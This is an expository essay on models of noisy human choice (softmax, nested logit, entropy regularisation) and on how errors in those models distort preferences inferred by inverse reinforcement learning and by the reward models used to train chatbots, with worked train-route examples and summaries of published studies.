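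The usual repair in economics is the nested logit model, which Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. It puts similar options into groups called nests, each with its own temperature αₖ. The value of a nest is

Wₖ = αₖ log Σ exp(Q/αₖ)

with the sum running over the options in the nest. The person chooses between nests by a softmax over these values at temperature α, and then chooses within the nest at temperature αₖ. If αₖ = α, this is the ordinary softmax. If αₖ is a quarter of α, adding the blue bus reduces driving only from 50% to 46%, and as αₖ approaches zero, driving stays at 50%.

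Wₖ has the same formula as the soft value. A nested logit is in effect an MCE policy for someone who first chooses between car and bus and then picks a colour, except that the temperature is lower for the second choice.

### Routes that overlap

Routes through a city usually overlap. In the earlier example of three paths from A to B, the MCE policy takes each path a third of the time. If paths 1 and 2 differ only in their last hundred metres, the same problem arises as with the buses, and half the trips should probably use path 3. A Boltzmann-rational agent does use path 3 half the time, but only because of where the paths fork. As Ziebart and colleagues point out, its probabilities are different for the return trip from B to A, although the roads are the same.

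Transport researchers have dealt with this problem using a model that is mathematically the same as the MCE policy. In 2013 Mogens Fosgerau, Emma Frejinger and Anders Karlström introduced the recursive logit, in which a driver chooses one road link after another. The value of being on link k is

V(k) = α log Σ exp( [ v(a|k) + V(a) ] / α )

where v(a|k) is the (usually negative) value of moving from link k to link a. This is the soft value without discounting. They derived it from Gumbel noise at each junction, and showed that it amounts to a softmax over every possible route, including routes that go round in circles. They estimated it on a road network with more than 7,000 links.

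The recursive logit model inherits the bus problem, so it includes a correction called link size, which adjusts the value of each link according to how much plausible routes overlap there. In 2015 Tien Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger extended the model to a nested recursive logit, where the temperature varies from link to link. To avoid estimating thousands of temperatures, they made the temperature depend on a few characteristics of each link. The nested model fitted significantly better than the original and better predicted trips it had not been fitted to.

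In the train example, letting the passenger on the direct train choose between reading and looking out of the window lowered the MCE probability of the connecting route from 73% to 58%. But those two activities are near-duplicates, like the red bus and the blue bus. If we apply the repair and lower the temperature for that choice from 10 minutes to 1, the probability rises to 72%. The repair makes the model more realistic, but it also removes nearly all of the model's caution about the connecting route. A KL penalty with a uniform reference policy leaves the probability at 58%.

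### Making the same mistake again

The MCE policy draws an action independently at each visit to a state. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person has taken route A for four days in a row. The MCE policy assigns route B the same probability on the fifth day as on the first, because earlier choices don't change its predictions once the reward is known.

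They suggest that a person draws a whole policy once and then keeps to it:

p(π) ∝ p₀(π) exp(β × expected total reward of π)

Here p₀ is the weight each policy has before rewards are taken into account. An observer starts with p₀ and updates it with Bayes' rule after each action, so after seeing someone take route A for four days, the observer predicts route A on the fifth.

Suppose that 100 people face the walker's fork every day, and that 12 take the bad path. Under the MCE policy, the 12 are a new random selection each day. If people instead draw a choice once and keep it, they are the same 12 each day. An observer can't tell the two accounts apart from the daily totals, but can by following one person for two days. Someone who took the bad path yesterday has a 12% chance of taking it today under the first account and is certain to take it under the second.

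Persistent errors also change how risky a plan is. If a traveller has an independent 10% chance of missing each of two connections, they catch both on 81% of days. If they instead misread the timetable on 10% of days and miss both connections as a result, they catch both on 90% of days. More importantly, people can plan around lapses they have noticed, but someone with a settled false belief about which platform to use has no reason to think the plan is risky.

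Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The models predicted each player's next action in three kitchens. The MCE policy did no better than random guessing in any of them. Their model did almost as well as one trained on many recordings of human play, although it used data only from the current game, which lasted about three minutes. In each kitchen, they found a situation where a player kept repeating the same poor move. Their model learned to predict this move, while the MCE policy kept predicting other actions.

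The comparison is weaker evidence against the MCE policy than it seems, because most of the recorded actions were "stay", where the player did nothing. A game had around 1,200 steps, or one every 0.15 seconds, so many of these pauses may just reflect human reaction time. A model that ignored rewards also scored well, largely by predicting "stay". When Laidlaw and Dragan excluded the "stay" actions, the MCE policy improved but still came behind the other two. They also chose its temperature based on how well it played the game rather than by fitting it to human play, and a fitted temperature might have predicted people better.

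Laidlaw and Dragan then trained robot partners. Those trained on the new model did consistently better with a simulated human than those trained on the MCE policy. Giving the robots a memory of the human's earlier moves made little further difference, which surprised the researchers. The improvement may therefore have come from practising with a wide variety of consistent partners rather than from adapting to a particular one.

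People probably make some persistent errors because they plan in large chunks. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes someone who decides between walking and taking a taxi across town and never thinks of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would be faster. Another example is a driver who first goes to their workplace, which is near their destination, because they know that route well. The paper's model still uses a softmax, but applies it to familiar routines as well as single actions. This greatly improved predictions of the goals of people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players follow links to get from one Wikipedia article to another.

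### Harder choices are noisier

A person who reliably chooses the cheaper of two otherwise identical tickets may still pick the wrong one when each has its own rules about refunds and changes, even if the same amount of money is at stake. A softmax with a single temperature predicts the same error rate for both decisions.

*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in 93,460 decisions made by over 4,600 people across 2,416 games. In each game, two players chose between two actions at the same time, and a table showed what each combination would pay. Players had a new opponent every time and received no feedback, so they could not learn from their mistakes.

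To see how much of this behaviour was predictable, Zhu and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the share of people choosing each action directly from the payoff table. They then measured what share of the network's improvement over random guessing other models achieved. Nash equilibrium achieved 22%. A softmax model with a single temperature for all games achieved 82%, but it also included risk aversion and assumed that players expect their opponents to choose at random.

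That is a good result for such a simple model. Most of the gap closed when a neural network set the temperature separately for each game. A model reached 96% when it had players think one step further and let both their own noise and the noise they expect from opponents vary by game. Letting the depth of reasoning vary as well added only one more percentage point.

The effect on choices can be large. If one action is 5 points better than the other, a player with α = 2 chooses it 92% of the time, but one with α = 8 only 65%. Zhu and colleagues found that noise depends on features such as how many steps of reasoning a game requires, how hard its trade-offs are, and how unequal the players' payoffs are. They combined these into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with about 1,000 new players. In the more complex games, people took longer, felt less sure of their decisions,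 and responded less to differences in payoff. The correlations with time and uncertainty were modest (0.23 and 0.24). The stakes were also small, with a maximum bonus of 50 cents, so players may have been unwilling rather than unable to think harder.

In the best-fitting models, people also act as though their opponents' choices were much noisier than their own. The average β was 9.3 for players' own choices and 1.1 for the choices they expected from opponents. This fits the suggestion that people distrust others' rationality more than their own, and it is slight evidence against the idea that they plan around their own mistakes.

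If the temperature varies between states, the plain entropy bonus can make an agent prefer choices where it makes more mistakes. Suppose the right move at a junction is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, and poor signs raise the traveller's temperature there from 3 to 10. The traveller now goes wrong 27% of the time instead of 3%. Yet with the plain bonus, the junction's soft value rises from 10.1 to 13.1, so the traveller prefers the junction with poor signs. With a KL penalty and a uniform reference policy, the value falls from 8.0 to 6.2. So when harder choices have higher temperatures, the two versions disagree even if every state has the same number of actions, and only the KL penalty makes the traveller avoid the harder choices.

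### Errors that lean one way

The softmax can model people as more or less accurate, but at any positive temperature it gives the higher-value option the higher probability. Some human errors reverse that order. In a 1992 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the median participant valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78, although the average payoffs are $5 and $95. Given a choice between the 5% chance and $8 for certain, someone with these valuations would take the gamble. A softmax over average payoffs predicts that they will take the $8 more than half the time, whatever the value of α.

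Prospect theory explains the pattern through probability weighting, in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. In the function that Tversky and Kahneman fitted, a 5% chance counts as about 13%. Prospect theory also fitted the cup-stacking choices better than a plain softmax did. These results show that it is a mistake to treat all departures from reward maximisation as noise. The softmax could still be the right way to describe the noise, since a model can apply it to distorted values instead of average payoffs.

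Models trained on very many choices can find such regularities without a theory. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on over ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted new participants' choices better than specialised cognitive models, many of which use a softmax. Wei Liu and Nai Ding then removed the instructions for several tasks or replaced them with misleading ones, and found that Centaur still often predicted what people had done. They concluded that it relies partly on statistical patterns in the answers and does not properly understand the tasks.

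Their criticism weakens Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it doesn't support the softmax. If a person's earlier answers help predict the next one, even without a description of the task, the errors may not be independent draws. But the patterns could also come from lasting differences in what people want, and we can't tell which explanation is right from good predictions alone.

A model can outperform the softmax models and still use the softmax function. Language models use it to turn scores into probabilities, and the neural network in Zhu and colleagues' study has a softmax as its last step. With unrestricted scores, the function can produce any set of positive probabilities, because each score can be set to α log p(a). A softmax model of human choice therefore makes specific predictions only because it ties the scores to rewards.

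### What is left after the repairs

Defenders of the entropy model can accept all this evidence and repair the model one part at a time. A reference policy allows for habits, nests allow for similar options, and a variable temperature allows for difficulty. Assuming that each person draws one policy and keeps it allows for persistent errors. Some evidence supports each change, but together they bring the model close to what Haile and colleagues warned about.

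The reference policy shows how this happens. With a KL penalty, the odds of two actions in a single choice are

log[ π(a) / π(b) ] = [ Q(a) − Q(b) ] / α + log[ π₀(a) / π₀(b) ]

If we can choose π₀ after seeing what people do, we can always pick one that makes the equation true. A free temperature α causes a similar problem when rewards are unknown because, as Pitis notes, doubling α and every reward leaves choices unchanged. We can therefore infer only the ratio of rewards to α from choices. If a traveller often goes wrong at one station, we can't tell from those errors alone whether they find it confusing or don't mind being late there.

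The equation does make a prediction if π₀ and α stay fixed while the rewards change. Suppose a commuter takes the direct train on 80% of days, with α at 10 minutes. If a new timetable makes that train 5 minutes faster, the odds of taking it should rise from 4 to 6.6, or 87% of days. A further 5-minute saving should raise the odds to 10.9, or 92% of days. The prediction is the same whatever produced the original habit, provided the habit doesn't adjust to the new timetable. Predictions of this kind did badly in the experiments on rational inattention.

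Researchers can also test a repaired model fairly by setting its extra parameters without using the choices they want to predict. Zhu and colleagues could calculate their complexity index for the 500 new games from the payoffs alone, before anyone had played them. For railway passengers, researchers would rate each station by its layout and signs, set its temperature from that rating, and then check how often people board the wrong train there. If the model predicted these errors well, that would support a version of entropy regularisation with a reference policy and a different temperature for each station, whereas the MCE policy that Skalse and Abate defend has neither.

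## What a wrong model of choice does to inferred preferences

A model's predictions of people's actions can be checked against what they go on to do, but preferences inferred from those actions can't be checked this way, because nobody can observe the traveller's reward function. Any error in the model of how people choose is therefore mistaken for part of what they want.

### Mistaking caution for taste

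Suppose a traveller takes the direct train on 80% of evenings. As in the earlier example of the last connection, the direct train takes 60 minutes and the connecting route takes 50, but going to the wrong platform loses 400 minutes. An observer who knows the timetable sets α at 10 minutes and wants to infer d, the traveller's dislike of the connecting route for its own sake, measured in minutes.

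Odds of 4 to 1 imply that the direct train is better by α log 4, or 13.9 minutes. A Boltzmann observer values the direct train at −60 and the connecting route at −50 − d, so

−60 − (−50 − d) = 13.9

and d is about 24 minutes. An MCE observer who assumes two harmless options aboard the direct train adds a bonus of 6.9 minutes to its value. That leaves less for dislike to explain, so this observer infers 17 minutes. Other assumptions give other answers:

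| What the observer assumes | Inferred dislike of the connecting route |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 24 minutes |
| MCE; two harmless options on the direct train | 17 minutes |
| MCE; ten harmless options on the direct train | 1 minute |
| MCE; a choice of two seats on every train | 31 minutes |
| KL penalty with a uniform reference policy | 17 minutes |
| Softmax over average times; traveller expects to miss 6% of connections | 0 minutes |

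Every row fits the observed 80%. If the last row is correct, the traveller doesn't dislike the connecting route and is only worried about going to the wrong platform, which would add 24 minutes on average. The Boltzmann observer would then be wrong to attribute all of this caution to a dislike of the route. The MCE observer with two harmless options would do little better, because the entropy bonus can explain at most 6.9 minutes of the caution.

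The observer's mistake can lead to wrong predictions when circumstances change. Suppose the station puts up signs so clear that nobody goes to the wrong platform. A traveller who avoided the connecting route only for fear of a slip now takes it 73% of the time, but the Boltzmann observer still predicts 20%. A journey planner that relied on the inferred dislike would keep recommending the slower train.

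Skalse and Abate distinguish between using inverse reinforcement learning to imitate behaviour and using it to find out what someone wants. For imitation, the inferred reward only has to help reproduce the behaviour, so a rough model of choice may be good enough. Until the signs go up, any row of the table can be used to predict how many people take each train. To find out what someone wants, the observer needs the right row, and can't identify it from the 80%.

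### Which errors the MCE model tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines what it means for a model to survive being wrong. Let g be the way a person really turns a reward function into a policy, and f the way the observer assumes they do. The observer sees the policy g(R₂), where R₂ is the true reward, and settles on some reward R₁ that would produce the same policy under f. The model f is robust to this error if, for all such rewards,

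f(R₁) = g(R₂) ⇒ R₁ ≡ R₂

where R₁ ≡ R₂ means that both rewards rank all policies in the same order. (Also, f must be able to explain every policy that g produces, and must recover the right order when it is true.) The evening traveller shows how a model can fail. The inferred reward ranks taking the direct train above making the connection successfully, and the true reward ranks them the other way round.

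By this standard, the MCE model tolerates a wrong α and no other error. The reason is that only three kinds of change to a reward function preserve the order of all policies:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- moving reward between earlier and later steps in a way that discounting cancels out (potential shaping);
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same.

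Potential shaping and moving reward between outcomes leave the MCE policy unchanged, and multiplying the rewards has the same effect as changing α. So when a person's behaviour differs from the assumed model, the observer recovers the right order of preferences only if the person follows an MCE policy with a different α. In the train example, a Boltzmann observer who set α at 20 would infer a dislike equivalent to 38 minutes instead of 24, but would still conclude that the traveller prefers the direct train.

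Inferring the order of policies with the Boltzmann model places equally strict conditions on behaviour. The conditions are looser if the observer only wants to know which policies are optimal, because behaviour then only has to give every action some probability and the optimal actions the highest. The inference about the evening traveller still fails, because the traveller usually takes the direct train, although an agent that never slipped would take the other.

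### Small errors, large consequences

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that an observer whose discount factor is slightly wrong may not recover even approximately the right order of policies, although the 2022 paper suggested that the order would presumably be nearly right. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale where 0 means the same order of policies, 1 means the opposite order, and unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, the observer has no guarantee of getting closer than 0.5. This holds for the optimal, Boltzmann and MCE models whenever actions affect what happens next.

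For example, suppose a walker can go straight home or stop at a café on the way. To any reward function, we can add γx for reaching the café and subtract x for walking on from there. With discount factor γ, these changes cancel when valued from the walker's starting point, so an observer who assumes γ = 0.98 can't infer x from the walker's behaviour. But if the real discount factor is 0.99, the same changes alter the value of stopping at the café by −0.01x. The café loses 10 in value if x = 1,000 and gains 10 if x = −1,000.

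A wrong model of what actions lead to is just as dangerous. Skalse and Abate describe a grid where someone who tries to step right on slippery ground goes right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If moves to the left have the opposite rewards, both functions produce the same behaviour on slippery ground, but on firm ground the first favours going right and the second favours going left.

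This result applies to the argument about trains. Tessler and colleagues showed that we can treat slips as changes in the world, so a traveller who allows for their own slips behaves like someone on slippery ground. An observer who doesn't know how often the traveller slips has the wrong transition model and, by the theorem, could make almost any error in inferring the traveller's preferences.

These are worst-case results, though, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. In the café example, it took rewards of 1,000 to shift a value by 10. An observer who could rule out such extreme rewards would limit the error, and Skalse and Abate accept that restrictions of this kind might avoid some of their negative results. But the observer would need to know that the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward function.

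They also prove that, for any continuous model of choice, a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Some of these cases seem harmless. Two people who prefer opposite routes by a tenth of a minute take their favourite 50.25% of the time at α = 10, so an observer could easily confuse them, but neither would mind the mistake much. However, someone who cares a great deal and chooses very erratically would behave the same way.

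### When a better model does help

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also prove that when actions are continuous, a very small change in how a person behaves can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. Their proof alters the probabilities of exactly those actions that appear in the data, which they think is unlikely to happen in practice.

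Their positive result applies when the reward depends on some unknown numbers θ, such as the traveller's dislike of connections. It says that

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and those the model predicts for someone with the true θ, averaged over the states the person visits. The bound requires that only one value of θ fits the data best. It also requires strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least c. Roughly speaking, an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises can't become attractive again later.

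For the Boltzmann observer, c is 0.0016 if the dislike lies between 0 and 24 minutes. The model predicts that a traveller with no dislike takes the direct train 27% of the time, but the traveller actually takes it 80% of the time, so D is 0.61. The bound then allows an error of up to 28 minutes, and the actual error is 24. If the model had been nearly right, with D at 0.01, the error could have been at most 3.5 minutes. Better models therefore give better inferences here, but the bound still allows a large error when the model is bad.

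Hong and colleagues also tested this on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed near-optimal play therefore misjudged where they were trying to land. The error shrank steadily as the researchers moved the assumed model closer to how people actually played.

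Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases many reward functions fit the data equally well, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether strong log-concavity normally holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two reward functions with close parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues concede much of this and give a simple navigation problem that violates log-concavity.

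The two sets of results are compatible. In Lunar Lander, the only unknown was the position of the landing pad, so rewards could not cancel out as they do at the café. A slightly wrong model of choice does little harm when the observer already knows nearly everything about a person's goals, but it may mislead an observer who has to infer those goals from scratch.

### What mistakes can reveal

If an observer does have the right model, a person's irrationality can help the observer infer their preferences. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, then measured how much an observer could learn about their rewards. In one test, a driver had one of four possible preferences, so an observer with no other information had a log loss of 1.386. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged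 into traffic in the same way whatever the preference, and watching this driver reduced the loss only to 1.383. A driver who planned three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough to them, and watching this driver reduced the loss to 0.690.

Caution could also reveal preferences. A traveller who never makes mistakes takes the connecting route however long the wait after a missed train, so their choice reveals nothing about how much they would mind the wait. A traveller who makes a mistake on one trip in twenty will switch to the direct train if they would mind the wait enough. An observer who knows this error rate can therefore learn something about how much the second traveller would mind the wait from the route they choose.

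When Chan and colleagues' observer wrongly assumed that a person was Boltzmann-rational, its inferences about their preferences were often worse than its initial guess. For example, suppose a person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The observer concludes that they value the small reward almost as much as the larger one. The observer often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. These were all simulations, which show the value of a good model but not how easy it would be to find one for real people.

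### Learning the biases as well

One obvious response is to learn the model of choice from behaviour along with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle both. They call a behavioural model a planner, and show that for any policy and any reward there is a planner that connects them. If someone takes the direct train every day, at least four explanations fit perfectly:

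- they like the direct train and choose what they like;
- they hate it and always choose what they hate;
- they want nothing, and just do this;
- they want to get home quickly and are afraid of slipping.

More observations don't help us choose between these explanations, because each can be extended to fit whatever the person does next. When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that in any reasonable programming language the absurd explanations are among the simplest, and that reversing both a person's goals and their planner adds almost nothing to the length of a description. They argue less formally that the explanation we would call sensible is more complicated, because it has to include all the details of human bias.

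An observer therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, which define what counts as a mistake and can't come from observation alone. The argument about trains is meant to supply one. Interpreting the experiment with the signs requires one too. If the traveller changes routes once the signs are up, most of us would conclude that they had been afraid of getting lost, but only because we assume that signs don't change how much someone likes connections. This is a much weaker assumption than the MCE model, and easier to defend.

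Attempts to learn biases have had limited success. Skalse and Abate describe a 2019 attempt by Rohin Shah and colleagues, who learned the model of choice and the reward in separate steps and ran into considerable practical difficulties.

### Learning from comparisons of chatbot answers

Developers of chatbots face the same problem when they train a language model on human judgements. People pick the better of two answers to a question, and the developers fit a reward r to these choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the widely used Bradley–Terry model, a softmax over the two rewards. The developers then train the chatbot to earn a high reward, with a KL penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. If the softmax misdescribes how people choose, the developers train the chatbot on the wrong reward.

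This can happen when a model of choice assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and 40% prefer another. When people choose between one answer of each kind, the fitted reward is correctly higher for the majority's favourite. If a second answer of the majority's kind is added, the majority's votes split 30–30, the minority's answer gets 40%, and the fitted reward is higher for the answer that fewer people want.

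Xu and colleagues reproduced this with real language models. GPT-4 simulated annotators who preferred GPT-4's informative answers to GPT-3.5's concise ones about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of answers learned this preference, but one trained on sets of four, three of them from GPT-4, did worse than guessing. The test used a single question and no human annotators, and Xu and colleagues say the flaw is not pronounced in the usual method, which uses pairs.

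Learning from comparisons of two options can also go wrong. Some methods use the probability that a chatbot gives an answer as that answer's reward. If there are 10 ways to phrase the majority's favourite and 100 ways to phrase the alternative, such a method can produce the favourite only 13% of the time, because it fits the odds between individual phrasings and the alternative has more of them. In simulations for *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), a policy that learned from comparisons of two options almost always chose the majority's favourite, but adding a third option made it switch to the other original option.

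Pairwise choices also can't show why people disagree. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), they can't identify different types of annotator, and developers would need rankings of at least three answers to do so. But Xu and colleagues' reward model failed on larger sets of answers, so developers who collect these rankings also need a better model of choice.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, measured Bradley–Terry's error on 1.8 million human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. When both answers came from versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times what Bradley–Terry predicts, so a predicted win rate of 70% should be 76%. A nested logit with a lower temperature for similar options would produce this pattern.

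Correcting for this error barely changed the order of the leaderboard. A developer can therefore usually rely on the simple model to tell which of two versions people prefer, but will underestimate how much they prefer it. Bakshi and colleagues caution that their data concern whole models across many questions, so the data don't show that the reward models used in training make the same error.
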